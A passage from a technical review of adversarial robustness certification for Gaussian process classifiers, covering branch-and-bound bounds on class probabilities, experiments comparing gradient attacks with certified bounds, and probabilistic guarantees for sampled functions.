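The objection does hold for changes of confidence within one class. Including the variance can make a change in the predicted probability larger, contrary to Smith and colleagues' argument that it always makes the change smaller. With the probit link, an input with a latent mean of 2 and a latent variance of 3 has a probability of 0.84. If an attacker finds an input with the same mean and almost no variance, the probability rises to 0.98. A bound on the latent mean cannot limit this attack because the mean has not changed. A system that acts only on predictions above 95% would then act on a case it should have referred to a person.

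Smith and colleagues also expected little benefit from including the variance, because with an RBF kernel the latent mean is usually near zero where the variance is high. This is plausible far from the data, but they did not test how much including the variance would tighten the bound.

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, do use the variance, and describe their result as generalising the adversarial bound to other kernels. They study a different classifier, which draws a random value from the GP's predictive distribution and chooses the class by its sign. An attacker starts at a training input and moves a fixed distance, measured by the kernel. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of the wrong class, using only that training input and the nearest one of the other class. In the one-dimensional example with training inputs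 at −1 and +1, an attacker who moves from +1 to 0.5 makes the random draw negative about 6% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the other training data barely affect the latent mean and that the mean stays on the correct side of zero. A classifier that decides by the mean would keep its label by assumption, so the theorem cannot show that such a classifier is safe. In their experiments on ImageNet photographs, Maeshima and Otsuka set the influence of the other training data to zero, and the computed limit failed for some images. The theorem also covers only attacks that start from training inputs, whereas the adversarial bound of Smith and colleagues covers every confident input.

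## Computing guaranteed bounds around a single input

Smith and colleagues' L0 bound covers every confident input, so it must allow for the worst combination of features anywhere in the input space. Blaas and colleagues consider only one test input and the perturbation region T around it. Their method computes the lowest and highest class probabilities in T to any precision the user chooses. Patanè and colleagues extended it in 2021 to regression and to most kernels in common use.

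### What has to be bounded

The classification of a test input x* is robust if the decision stays the same throughout T. Blaas and colleagues also define a graded version, δ-robustness, which requires the class probabilities at every point of T to differ from those at x* by at most δ. This version also covers attacks that change the classifier's confidence but not its decision.

In the two-class case, both properties depend on two numbers, the lowest and highest probability of class +1 in T, written p_min and p_max. The decision is the same throughout T exactly when both lie on the same side of 0.5. The classification is δ-robust when p_min and p_max are both within δ of the probability at x*.

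Since any evaluated point supplies an upper limit on p_min and a lower limit on p_max, the work lies in finding the opposite limits.

The calculations are simplest when T is a box, which is the shape an L-infinity limit produces. For an L2 limit, one can start with the smallest box around the ball, since a guarantee for the box also covers the ball. If the box is too large, one can cut it into pieces and discard those entirely outside the ball.

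The earlier two-point example has training inputs −1 and +1, weights −1.157 and +1.157, and a length-scale of 1. Let the test input be 1.1, which may change by up to 0.3 in either direction, so T = [0.8, 1.4]. The probability of class +1 at 1.1 is 0.846.

### From kernel values to the latent mean

The latent mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, so the method starts with a single kernel value. With an RBF kernel, k(x, xᵢ) depends on x only through the squared distance zᵢ = |x − xᵢ|².

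The smallest and largest zᵢ on a box are easy to find because each feature contributes to the squared distance separately. The distance is smallest when every feature takes the permitted value nearest to the training input, and largest when every feature is at the end of its interval farthest from the training input. The kernel value falls as the distance grows, so these two distances also give its range.

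In the example, k(x, 1) lies between 0.923 and 1, and k(x, −1) lies between 0.056 and 0.198. The first has a positive weight and the second a negative one, so the mean cannot be lower than

μ(x) ≥ 1.157 × (0.923 − 0.198) = 0.839

The true minimum is 0.905, at x = 0.8. The bound is too low because it combines the minimum of k(x, 1), which is 0.923 at x = 1.4, with the maximum of k(x, −1), which is 0.198 at x = 0.8, the opposite end of T.

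Patanè and colleagues lose much less by bounding each kernel value with straight lines in zᵢ instead of constants. Plotted against zᵢ, the RBF kernel is a convex curve, meaning that it bends upwards. The chord joining its two end points therefore lies above the curve, and any tangent lies below it. They take the tangent at the midpoint of the range of zᵢ. To bound the mean from below, terms with positive weights use the tangent and terms with negative weights use the chord. If aᵢ is the intercept of the chosen line and bᵢ its slope, then

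μ(x) ≥ Σᵢ tᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ zᵢ)

The right-hand side is a sum of squared distances with fixed coefficients, which splits into a separate quadratic for each feature. A quadratic on an interval has its minimum either at an end or at its turning point, so a few evaluations per feature give the exact minimum of the sum. Swapping the chords and tangents gives the upper bound on the mean. (The 2021 preprint leaves the weights tᵢ out of its formula for the mean, so anyone implementing the method should derive it afresh.)

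In the example, the tangent gives k(x, 1) ≥ 0.999 − 0.480(x − 1)² and the chord gives k(x, −1) ≤ 0.380 − 0.056(x + 1)². Together they give

μ(x) ≥ 1.157 × [0.619 − 0.480(x − 1)² + 0.056(x + 1)²]

The expression in brackets is smallest at x = 0.8, where the bound is 0.9045, compared with a true minimum of 0.9047. The lines give such a tight bound because both must be evaluated at the same x, rather than one at 0.8 and the other at 1.4.

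Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced the linear bounds in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2019) and used them for a probabilistic guarantee on functions drawn from the posterior.

### The latent variance

The variance is harder to bound because it depends on products of pairs of kernel values. For the RBF kernel, the variance is s² − rᵀSr, where r is the vector k(x) of kernel values, so it is largest where rᵀSr is smallest.

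As x moves through T, r traces out a curved set that is hard to optimise over. Blaas and colleagues replace it with a larger set that has flat sides. They treat the entries of r as separate variables and require only that each stays within its range and satisfies linear inequalities linking it to x. This replacement, called a relaxation, allows every r that an input in T can produce, along with some that no input produces. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum of rᵀSr, so the resulting upper bound on the variance is never too small.

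The relaxed problem is a convex quadratic programme, so every local minimum is also a global one, and standard software can solve it. In the example, when the two kernel values are constrained only by their ranges, the solution is k(x, 1) = 0.923 and k(x, −1) = 0.125. No input in T produces this pair, but it gives an upper bound of 0.148 on the variance, close to the true maximum of 0.143 at x = 1.4.

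For the lowest variance, the task is to make rᵀSr as large as possible. This is a concave problem, which may have many local optima, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Blaas and colleagues settle for a limit that is safe but not exact:

1. They rotate the variables to the eigenvectors of S. In the new variables r̂ᵢ, the product rᵀSr becomes Σᵢ λᵢ r̂ᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues, and the pairs disappear.
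2. They find the smallest and largest possible value of each r̂ᵢ by solving two linear programmes, optimisation problems in which everything is linear.
3. They replace each −λᵢ r̂ᵢ² with its chord over that range. This curve bends downwards, so the chord lies below it.
4. They solve one last linear programme with the chords in place of the curves.

With N training points, this takes 2N + 1 linear programmes. In the example, again using only the kernel ranges, the lower limit is −0.011. A variance cannot be negative, so one can raise the limit to 0, which is the true minimum and occurs at the training input x = 1.

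A strict proof must also account for rounding. An optimiser usually stops slightly above the minimum of rᵀSr, and using that value would make the upper limit on the variance slightly too low. Many solvers also report a lower bound on the minimum, which is safer to use.

### From latent bounds to probabilities

With the probit link, the class probability rises with the mean, so the lower limit on p_min uses the lowest mean, μᴸ. Because variance pulls the probability towards 0.5, the choice of variance depends on the sign of μᴸ:

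- if μᴸ ≥ 0, then p_min ≥ Φ(μᴸ / √(1 + largest variance))
- if μᴸ < 0, then p_min ≥ Φ(μᴸ / √(1 + smallest variance))

For example, if μᴸ is −0.5 and the variance lies between 0 and 3, the probability is 0.40 at a variance of 3 and 0.31 at a variance of 0, so 0.31 is the valid lower limit. The upper limit on p_max uses the highest mean, with the smallest variance if that mean is positive and the largest if it is negative.

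In the two-point example, the constant bounds give a lowest mean of 0.839 and a largest variance of 0.148, so p_min is at least Φ(0.839/√1.148), or 0.783. This is enough to prove that every point in T is in class +1. The true p_min is 0.813, at x = 0.8. Part of the gap comes from the mean bound, and the rest comes from pairing the lowest mean, at the left end of T, with the largest variance, at the right end.

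With a logistic curve, also called the logit link, the probability is an integral with no closed form. Blaas and colleagues cut the latent axis into slices. Within each slice, they replace the curve L(f) with its value at the lower end c, and multiply this by the smallest probability that the latent value falls into the slice:

p_min ≥ Σ L(c) × (smallest probability of the slice over T)

A slice's probability is smallest when the mean is as far as possible from the slice's midpoint and the variance is at either its smallest or largest value, so both variances are tried. Using the upper end of each slice and the slice's largest probability gives the upper limit on p_max. The method works for any continuous curve that never decreases.

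Suppose the latent mean and variance are both exactly 1 and the axis has three slices, with cuts at 0 and 1. The slices have probabilities 0.159, 0.341 and 0.5. The logistic curve is 0.5 at 0 and 0.731 at 1, so the class probability lies between 0.54 and 0.83. The true value is about 0.70, and more slices would narrow the interval. On a real region, the slice probabilities may reach their minimums at different means and variances. These minimums then sum to less than 1, which loosens the bound further.

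The logistic curve is symmetric in the same way as the probit curve, so extra variance again pulls the average towards 0.5. The same rule therefore gives the worst mean and variance, and a single integral then gives the limit. Slices are still useful for computing that integral with a known maximum error.

### Several classes

With C classes, each class has its own latent value, and the slices become boxes in a C-dimensional space. The softmax probability of a class rises with its own latent value and falls with the latent value of any other class, so its minimum and maximum over a box are at corners. Blaas and colleagues bound the probability that the latent values fall into a box by a product of one-dimensional probabilities, each conditional on the latent values of other classes. The two-class formulas then apply to each factor.

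The number of boxes grows quickly. Ten slices per class make 1,000 boxes for three classes and ten billion for ten classes.

Deciding whether the label can change is also harder with more than two classes. A class can win with a probability of 0.4 if the others each have less, so the threshold of 0.5 is stricter than necessary. Comparing the range of each class separately can also fail to show that a label is safe. Suppose the probability of the chosen class ranges from 0.40 to 0.60 over T and that of its strongest rival from 0.20 to 0.45. The ranges overlap, but the rival may reach 0.45 only where the chosen class has 0.50. Blaas and colleagues therefore point out that one should bound the smallest difference over T between the probabilities of the chosen class and its strongest rival.

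### Other kernels

The argument for the mean used only two facts: the RBF kernel is a convex function of squared distance, and a weighted sum of squared distances is easy to minimise on a box. Both facts still hold when the kernel is rational quadratic or Matérn, two common alternatives that also decay with distance, so only the lines change. The exponential kernel, for which Smith and colleagues needed a combination of seven RBF kernels, is also convex in squared distance.

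Patanè and colleagues write the general kernel as a one-dimensional curve applied to a simpler function of the two inputs. It must be possible to bound the curve with straight lines, and weighted sums of the simpler function must be easy to optimise. For a periodic kernel, the simpler function is sin² of a multiple of the difference between the inputs, instead of the squared distance. A weighted sum of shifted sin² terms with the same period is a constant plus a single sine wave, so its extremes on an interval are just as easy to find. If the curve bends downwards, the chord gives the lower bound and the tangent gives the upper bound.

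### Splitting the region

All these bounds improve on smaller regions, where the kernel values have less room to vary. Branch and bound exploits this by cutting T into pieces and spending its effort where the bounds are weakest. To find p_min within a tolerance ε, the algorithm of Blaas and colleagues keeps a list of regions, at first containing only T, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the region with the lowest lower limit on the probability.
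2. Bound the latent mean and variance on this region, and convert them into a new lower limit.
3. Evaluate the classifier at a few points in the region. Good candidates are the points at which the optimisers found the extreme means and variances.
4. If the region's upper and lower limits are still more than ε apart, cut it in two and put both halves on the list.

The lower limit for all of T is the smallest lower limit among its pieces, and the upper limit is the lowest probability evaluated so far. The algorithm stops once the two limits are within ε of each other.

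The next table shows the first split in the two-point example, at the midpoint 1.1. It uses the constant bounds on the kernel values because the straight-line bounds would make the bounds on the mean nearly tight even before the split.

| Region | Lower limit on the mean | Upper limit on the variance | Lower limit on the probability of +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.8, 1.4] | 0.839 | 0.148 | 0.783 |
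| [0.8, 1.1] | 0.905 | 0.039 | 0.813 |
| [1.1, 1.4] | 0.940 | 0.148 | 0.810 |

Splitting T once is enough to find the minimum of the mean. In the left half, k(x, 1) is lowest and k(x, −1) is highest at the same point, x = 0.8, so the lower bound of 0.905 equals the mean at that point. In the right half, the mean cannot go below 0.940, so the minimum over T is 0.905.

For the probability, the lower limit on T rises from 0.783 to 0.810. Evaluating the classifier at 0.8 gives 0.813, which leaves a gap of 0.003. The algorithm stops here if the tolerance is 0.01, but with a tolerance of 0.001 it next cuts the right half at 1.25, since that half now has the lowest limit. The new pieces have lower limits of 0.833 and 0.819. Both are above 0.813, so neither piece can contain the minimum and the algorithm discards them.

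Splitting a region can also determine whether it contains an adversarial example. On the larger region [0.1, 3], the constant bounds allow a mean as low as −0.475, so they cannot exclude one. After a split at 1.55, the lower bounds on the mean are 0.140 on the left and 0.112 on the right. Both are positive, which proves that the whole region is in class +1.

A user can stop the algorithm at any moment and still have a valid result. The pieces always cover T, and each has a correct lower limit, so the smallest of these is a correct lower limit for T. Stopping early only leaves a wider interval. To decide whether the label can change, the algorithm can stop once the lower limit on p_min exceeds 0.5 or the probability at an evaluated point falls below 0.5.

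### The convergence theorem

Blaas and colleagues prove that the gap can be made as small as the user likes. Their theorem assumes that the latent mean and variance are Lipschitz continuous on T, meaning that the rate at which they change is bounded. This always holds for RBF kernels. For any ε > 0, there is then a slicing of the latent axis and a length r such that the upper and lower limits differ by at most ε on every region with sides shorter than r. Finitely many cuts divide T into regions that small, so the algorithm finishes after finitely many steps.

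The proof allows an error of ε/2 from each of two sources. Replacing the S-shaped curve with steps adds an error of at most ε/2 if there are at least 2/ε slices and the curve rises by the same amount in each. For ε = 0.02, this means 100 slices. The regions must also be small enough that the mean and variance hardly change within them, which keeps the remaining error below ε/2. With the probit link, slices are unnecessary and only the second error arises.

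The theorem applies in practice only if the computed bounds on the mean and variance also approach the true extremes as the regions shrink. Constant bounds on the kernel values are enough, but linear bounds converge faster. On small regions, halving the side lengths roughly halves the error of constant bounds and quarters the error of linear bounds.

The theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will finish soon. Deciding a close case by proof may require examining a very large number of regions, whereas an attacker's search can return a result quickly.

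### How the cost grows

In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary within T. Halving every side of a box gives 1,024 pieces in ten dimensions, and quartering every side gives about a million. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can vary, even halving every side would produce more pieces than any computer could process. Branch and bound usually avoids most of these pieces by discarding large regions early, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

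Blaas and colleagues measured the running time on a laptop, using images of 3s and 8s reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They computed p_max to within a tolerance of 0.025 for 50 test images, letting between one and ten selected pixels vary. When each pixel could change by 0.25 either way, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds once more than seven pixels varied. When each could change by only 0.125, the computation took only a few seconds even with ten pixels. Running time therefore depends on the region's size as well as its dimension, because the bounds on a smaller box need fewer cuts.

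In these tests, tightening the tolerance increased the running time less than adding dimensions did. With five pixels and a permitted change of 0.25, the algorithm took less than 2 seconds on average for any tolerance of 0.01 or more. A tolerance of 0.01 is precise enough for most purposes, since few decisions depend on a difference of one percentage point.

The work on each region grows with the number of training points, N. Bounding the mean takes time proportional to N. The upper limit on the variance requires solving a quadratic programme with one variable for each feature and each training point. The lower limit takes the most computation. With 1,000 training points and ten features, it requires solving 2,001 linear programmes with 1,010 variables each, for every region. A sparse GP reduces this computation because its formulas for the mean and variance involve only the inducing points.

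The probit link also reduces computation. When the lowest mean is positive, the bound on p_min uses only the largest variance, so the 2N + 1 linear programmes are unnecessary. If only the label matters, the variance isn't needed for a two-class model.

Other researchers have looked for bounds that take less computation. *Safety Guarantees for Planning Based on Iterative Gaussian Processes* (2019), which concerns control systems rather than classifiers, optimises its bounds analytically, without a separate optimiser. For each region, this takes time proportional to N for the mean and N² for the variance. Refining the bounds by branch and bound still takes time exponential in the dimension in the worst case.

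*An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Posterior Mean Functions* (2026) finds the exact global minimum of the mean by repeatedly splitting the input region. It uses tight piecewise bounds for selected kernel terms and formulas that are faster to compute for the rest. The paper covers regression, but the latent mean of a GP classifier is also a weighted sum of kernel terms, with weights of both signs. Since the sign of the mean decides the label in a two-class model, such an algorithm could also certify labels. It would not give the range of probabilities, which also depends on the variance.

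### What one certificate covers

A certificate depends on the approximation that supplied t and S. The noise-free formulas guarantee a probability of at least 0.81 throughout [0.8, 1.4]. Training a classifier on the same two labels with the Laplace approximation gives a probability of only about 0.63 at 0.8, so the predicted class is the same but the 0.81 bound no longer holds. For the same reason, a certificate for a Laplace or EP model does not apply to the exact Bayesian posterior, which may give different probabilities or even a different class.

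A new test input needs a new calculation, even when the permitted change stays the same. A change of up to 0.3 keeps the test input 1.1 within the interval [0.8, 1.4], but it could move a test input of 0.9 down to 0.6, which is outside that interval.

A certificate can also cover wrong predictions. Suppose the true boundary in the example is at 1.2. Inputs between 1.2 and 1.4 then belong to class −1, and the certificate proves that the model misclassifies all of them. An attacker starting from 1.1 would not need a gradient, because moving the input anywhere in that range changes its true class but not the model's prediction.

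## What the computed bounds found in trained models

Blaas and colleagues ran their branch-and-bound algorithm on trained GP classifiers in 2020, and Patanè and colleagues extended the experiments in the 2022 journal version. Both groups used the bounds to check how much gradient attacks miss and to compare ways of training a GP.

### The models and the features an attacker could change

All the classifiers had an RBF kernel. The researchers chose the length-scales and prior variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under the model. Each two-class model was trained on 1,000 examples. The accuracy figures in the table are from the journal version.

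| Data | Inputs to the model | Inputs perturbed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, two classes | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| Spam | 11 | 11 | 93% |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 196 | up to 10 | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt against shirt | 196 | up to 10 | 90% |
| MNIST, 3, 5 and 8 | 196 | ranked one at a time | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt, shirt and pullover | 196 | ranked one at a time | 85% |

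The synthetic points come from a round Gaussian cloud, shifted by 5 along one axis for the first class and along the other axis for the second. A classifier should make only about two errors in 10,000 on classes that far apart, so an accuracy of 98% suggests a poor fit or more overlap than described. For the spam data, the researchers repeatedly fitted a logistic regression and dropped the least useful features until accuracy began to fall. This left 11 of the 57 features, including the frequency of the word "free" and the share of dollar signs.

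The experiments used images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and let only a few pixels vary. Most tests used pixels chosen with SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive patches in an image. One test used the three pixels with the shortest length-scales, because the latent function changes fastest as those pixels vary. Each feature that was allowed to vary could change by up to γ in either direction. For pixels, γ is measured in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the other data it is measured in standard deviations.

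### What the gradient attacks missed

Blaas and colleagues compared their bounds with GPFGS, the one-step gradient attack of Grosse and colleagues, on four test inputs: a synthetic point, a message from the spam data, an image of an 8 with ten free pixels and an image of a 3 with three free pixels. They raised γ in steps and recorded the worst class probability each method found. Branch and bound found an adversarial example for all four inputs. GPFGS found one only for the message, where the classifier is close to linear. It failed on both digits even at γ = 1, which lets a free pixel take any brightness.

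A single step of the same size in every feature always ends at a corner of the box T. With ten free pixels, the box has 1,024 corners, and for each γ the attack tries only the one that the gradient at the original image points to. If the latent function curves, another corner may be worse.

Part of the failure on the digits could have another cause, an error in the published GPFGS pseudocode. The pseudocode always raises the latent mean, but an attack on an input in class +1 needs to lower it. Blaas and colleagues rewrote the attack in Matlab from the original Python code. If they carried this error over, the attack changed one of the two digits in the wrong direction, since a 3 and an 8 need opposite changes. The error can't explain the failure on the synthetic point, because the attacker needed to raise the probability there.

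Patanè and colleagues added a Carlini-Wagner attack and replaced one of the digits with a shirt from Fashion-MNIST. The new attack came closer to the true worst case at large γ, but it fell short on the spam data and was less accurate at small γ on the synthetic point. They concluded that both attacks "often underestimate" the effect of the worst perturbation, which is a milder conclusion than the one from 2020.

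Both groups plot the gap between attack and bound but don't quantify it. The two-point example from earlier sections gives an idea of how large it can get. For an input at 1.5 and a limit of 2, following the gradient lowers the probability of class +1 only to 0.51, but the true minimum is 0.28, at −0.5.

The comparison proves that these attacks can miss real adversarial examples, but not how often, because the researchers selected the inputs and show only a handful. The 2020 models also used the Laplace approximation and only 10 to 40 evaluations of the marginal likelihood, settings that gave less robust classifiers in the same paper's experiments. Neither group tried a gradient attack with many random starting points, which would be a fairer comparison for a method that searches the whole box.

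Patanè and colleagues also checked the bounds on the synthetic data by evaluating the classifier at 10,000 grid points in each region and comparing the extremes with the computed bounds. The extremes never fell outside the bounds. For 50 random test points, the average gap was almost zero after 250 iterations of branch and bound. Convergence was fastest when the worst point was a corner of the box, which the algorithm found at once.

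### Effects of inference and training

To compare training methods, both groups measured how far the class probability can move within T:

δ = p_max − p_min

A smaller δ means a more robust prediction. δ was computed with γ = 0.1 for 50 random test points per dataset. The models were trained with either Laplace or EP for 10, 40 or 100 epochs (evaluations of the marginal likelihood).

EP gave more robust models than Laplace on every dataset. On the synthetic data and on 3 against 8, δ with EP was about a fifth of its value with Laplace. The difference was smallest on the spam data. Training for more epochs also lowered δ.

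Blaas and colleagues then measured how close each approximation came to a reference posterior computed with HMC, though they don't specify which distance they used.

| Data | Laplace, distance from HMC | EP, distance from HMC | EP's advantage in δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 | about 5 times |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 | smallest of the datasets |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | about 5 times |

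Patanè and colleagues extended the comparison to three sparse approximations, FIC, DTC and VAR, all combined with EP. They trained on 250 to 7,500 images, summarised by 100 to 500 inducing points picked at random from the training data, and set γ to 0.15. With FIC and VAR, more training images generally made the model more robust. VAR became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 images, and the correction for this made it less robust again. With DTC, robustness got slightly worse on MNIST and stayed level on Fashion-MNIST. The number of inducing points had little effect, although Smith and colleagues had found that going from two to ten could destroy their L0 guarantee. The two results are compatible because the studies used different ranges of inducing points and the L0 bound has to hold for every confident input.

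### Does a more accurate posterior cause the robustness?

Patanè and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the accuracy of the posterior approximation, which is generally better with EP than with Laplace. They also cite the theorem of Carbone and colleagues that gradients cancel under the exact posterior. That theorem gives their conclusion little support, because it covers only directions at right angles to the data, and these attackers could move in any direction the free features allowed.

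On all three datasets, the approximation closer to HMC is also the more robust one, and on spam, where the two are about equally close, their robustness hardly differs. But the size of the gain in robustness doesn't closely match the difference in distance. EP is over seven times closer to HMC on the synthetic data and only 1.6 times closer on the digits, yet δ improves by about the same factor on both. Three datasets are also a very small sample for a correlation.

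The other findings are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. Extra training epochs change the model by changing its length-scales and prior variance, but they don't make Laplace or EP a better approximation. In the journal version's regression task, which predicts 14 outputs from 16 measurements of water quality, robustness also rose with the number of epochs. GP regression with Gaussian noise has an exact posterior at every epoch, so better inference cannot explain that rise. In the sparse models, adding inducing points barely affected robustness, although it generally brings the approximation closer to the full GP. Adding training images, which gives the model more information about the classes, did affect robustness.

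A smoother fit could explain the effect of the epochs. In the two-point example, with a test input at 1.1 and γ = 0.1, δ is about 0.09 at a length-scale of 0.3 and about 0.005 at a length-scale of 1. Both posteriors are exact, so the difference comes from the length-scale alone. If training lengthened initially short length-scales, δ would fall. Neither paper reports the fitted length-scales next to the robustness figures. The comparison of EP with Laplace has the same problem, because each method normally fits its hyperparameters to its own estimate of the marginal likelihood.

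Differences in confidence could also explain why EP did better than Laplace. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a δ of zero, so low confidence can look like robustness. But low confidence can't easily explain EP's advantage, since Kuss and Rasmussen found that it is Laplace that makes a GP underconfident. High confidence can also lower δ, because the probability curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

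Suppose z, the value that the probit formula converts into a probability, is three times as large in model B as in model A at every input. The two models then assign the same class to every input, so any attack that changes one model's label also changes the other's.

| Range of z in model A over T | δ, model A | δ, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.053 | 0.007 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.236 |

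The more confident model looks almost eight times more robust away from the boundary, but three times less robust at the boundary. Most test inputs of an accurate classifier lie away from the boundary, so an average over random inputs would make the more confident model look more robust. This effect could explain some or even all of EP's fivefold advantage.

Comparing the largest γ at which each model's label is still certified would remove the effect of confidence, because the label in a two-class GP depends only on the sign of the latent mean. Using the same length-scales for both approximations would remove the effect of smoothness. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a practical preference for EP, which Nickisch and Rasmussen recommend anyway for its accuracy, but does not establish what causes the difference.

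### Using the bounds to explain predictions

The bounds can also show which features matter to a prediction. Blaas and colleagues let one feature rise by up to γ, then fall by up to γ, and compared the highest and lowest probabilities of the class in the two cases. If both are lower when the feature rises, the feature counts against the class. They compared the resulting score with LIME, a widely used tool that explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around the input.

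On the synthetic data, LIME got the direction of both features wrong on average. The bounds were wrong in the same way when γ was small, but correct at γ = 2. The input at 1.5 in the two-point example has a similarly misleading local slope. On the spam data, where the classifier is close to linear, the two methods agreed.

For one image of a 3, the bounds identified a patch on the left whose brightening would turn the digit into an 8. Whitening that patch lowered the model's probability for a 3 from 0.58 to 0.40. Patanè and colleagues then altered pixels in order of importance on six images. In some cases, changing the class took more than three times as many pixels with LIME's ranking as with the ranking from the bounds. On the clothing images, altering a few pixels at the border that mean little to a person was enough to change the class.

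### From ten pixels to a whole image

An adversarial example that changes ten pixels is still valid when the attacker may change all 196, but a certificate for ten pixels does not extend to the whole image, because it assumes that the other 186 stay fixed. Each certificate covers only one of the about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pixels out of 196. SIFT selects pixels that are visually distinctive, and these may not be the ones the classifier is most sensitive to.

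The values of δ have the same limitation. They are smaller for the images than for the synthetic and spam data because, as Patanè and colleagues note, only the most influential SIFT features could change. The smaller values therefore don't show that image classifiers are more robust than spam filters.

Running time limits the size of the tests. At the speeds that Blaas and colleagues measured, computing one limit for 50 images can take about three and a half hours with more than seven free pixels and γ = 0.25. The work on each region also grows with the number of free pixels. Patanè and colleagues' general method for computing the upper limit on the variance solves a quadratic programme with d + 2N + Nd variables, where d is the number of features and N the number of training points. The time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of variables. For 1,000 training images, going from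 10 to 196 free pixels raises the number of variables from about 12,000 to 198,000 and the time by a factor of about 4,500. Two-class label certificates can skip this step, and sparse GPs make it faster, but neither reduces the number of regions.

The required computation also grows with the number of classes. At a tolerance of 0.01, guaranteeing convergence takes on the order of a million latent boxes for three classes and 10²⁰ for ten, so the method is impractical even for the full set of MNIST digits.

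### Larger tests since 2022

A limited search for later work found no independent replication of these experiments and no faster certifier for GP classifiers tested on whole images. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, from 2025, still cites the same group's papers for robustness guarantees on GPs. The 2026 branch-and-bound algorithm for the latent mean could be a starting point for a faster certifier.

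Maeshima and Otsuka worked at a far larger scale, with 500 images per class and 150,528 inputs per image (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Their bound on an attacker's success did not hold for some images, so it is not a certificate. They altered each photograph by moving it a distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other class, which was about 90 away on average, rather than by optimising an attack.

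Gaussian smoothing provides certificates for any model architecture and scales to ImageNet, according to *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). It adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the classifier's answers, and the average provably changes slowly as the input moves. One could apply it to a GP classifier, but the guarantee would hold for the smoothed classifier and not for the GP's own predictions, as Patanè and colleagues also point out. Because the averages come from random samples, the guarantee also has a small chance of error, which the bounds from branch and bound do not.

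## Guarantees for sampled functions and for hybrid networks

Blaas and colleagues certify the averaged prediction, which is the class probability a user sees. A trained GP is still a distribution over functions, so one can also draw a single function from it. In 2019, Cardelli and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, studied how likely such a function is to change by more than δ somewhere in the perturbation region T.

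### Two meanings of robustness

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) name the two kinds of guarantee in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output at every point of T. Decision robustness means that the decision based on the averaged prediction is safe at every point of T. The distinction also applies to GPs.

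The two-point example shows that a decision can be robust even when probabilistic robustness is well below 1. For the test input 0.5 and T = [0.1, 0.9], the latent mean is positive throughout T, so the decision is robust. But at x = 0.1 the latent mean is 0.140 and the variance is 0.344, so about 41% of sampled functions are negative there. At least 41% of sampled functions therefore put some point of T in class −1.

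The reverse can happen near the decision boundary. For the test input 0.01 and T = [−0.01, 0.03], sampled functions have a slope of about 1.40, with a standard deviation of 0.39. They typically change by about 0.03 within T, and a change of more than 0.1 is practically impossible. The averaged decision still flips within T because the latent mean changes sign at 0.

The relevant guarantee depends on the use. An engineer who learns a machine's behaviour from data may regard the real machine as one unknown function, and then a guarantee for sampled functions is relevant. An attack on an ordinary GP classifier targets the averaged prediction, so the guarantee should cover that average.

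A guarantee for sampled functions also has to cover all of T at once. Cardelli and colleagues give the example of ten independent outputs, each safe with a probability of 0.85. All ten are safe with a probability of only 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. Maeshima and Otsuka's theorem has a similar weakness, because it bounds their randomised classifier's error at only one altered input. If the classifier makes a new random draw for each query, an attacker with a 6% chance of success per attempt has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

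### Bounding the largest drop

Cardelli and colleagues start from the drop f(x*) − f(x) between the test input x* and another point x of T. For each x the drop is Gaussian, with mean μ(x*) − μ(x) and variance

v(x) = σ²(x*) + σ²(x) − 2c(x*, x)

where c is the posterior covariance. A sampled function drops by more than δ somewhere in T exactly when the supremum of the drop, its largest value over T, exceeds δ. Mathematicians know the exact distribution of this supremum for very few GPs, so the method computes an upper bound on the probability:

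1. Separate the mean from the random part. If M is the largest drop of the latent mean in T, the random part has to contribute more than δ − M.
2. Apply the Borell-TIS inequality to the random part. If its expected supremum is E and its largest variance is ξ, the supremum exceeds u with probability at most exp(−(u − E)²/2ξ), for any u above E. (The paper's appendix omits the minus sign.)
3. Bound E with Dudley's entropy integral. This measures the distance d between two inputs by the standard deviation of the difference between their function values, and counts the balls of radius z needed to cover T. If the count is N(z), then E is at most 12 ∫ √(ln N(z)) dz. A high count means that function values in T vary more independently, which gives the function more chances to reach an extreme.
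4. Bound the count. If d(x₁, x₂) ≤ K|x₁ − x₂| and T is a cube with side D in m dimensions, then N(z) ≤ (1 + √m KD/z)^m.

Together, these steps give

P(drop > δ somewhere in T) ≤ exp(−η²/2ξ)

η = δ − M − 12 ∫ √(m ln(1 + √m KD/z)) dz

The integral runs from 0 to half the largest distance d in T, and the bound holds only if η is positive. A second theorem covers changes in both directions and models with several outputs.

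All the inputs to this formula come from the kernel and the training data. The chords and tangents that bound a latent mean also bound M, and a convex quadratic programme bounds ξ. By the triangle inequality, the largest distance is at most 2√ξ. The appendix gives 2ξ instead, which is too small when ξ is below 1, so code that follows it could report invalid bounds. For K, Cardelli and colleagues use the prior, because conditioning on data cannot increase the distances. With the RBF kernel this gives K = s/ℓ, the prior standard deviation divided by the length-scale.

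### How loose the bound can be

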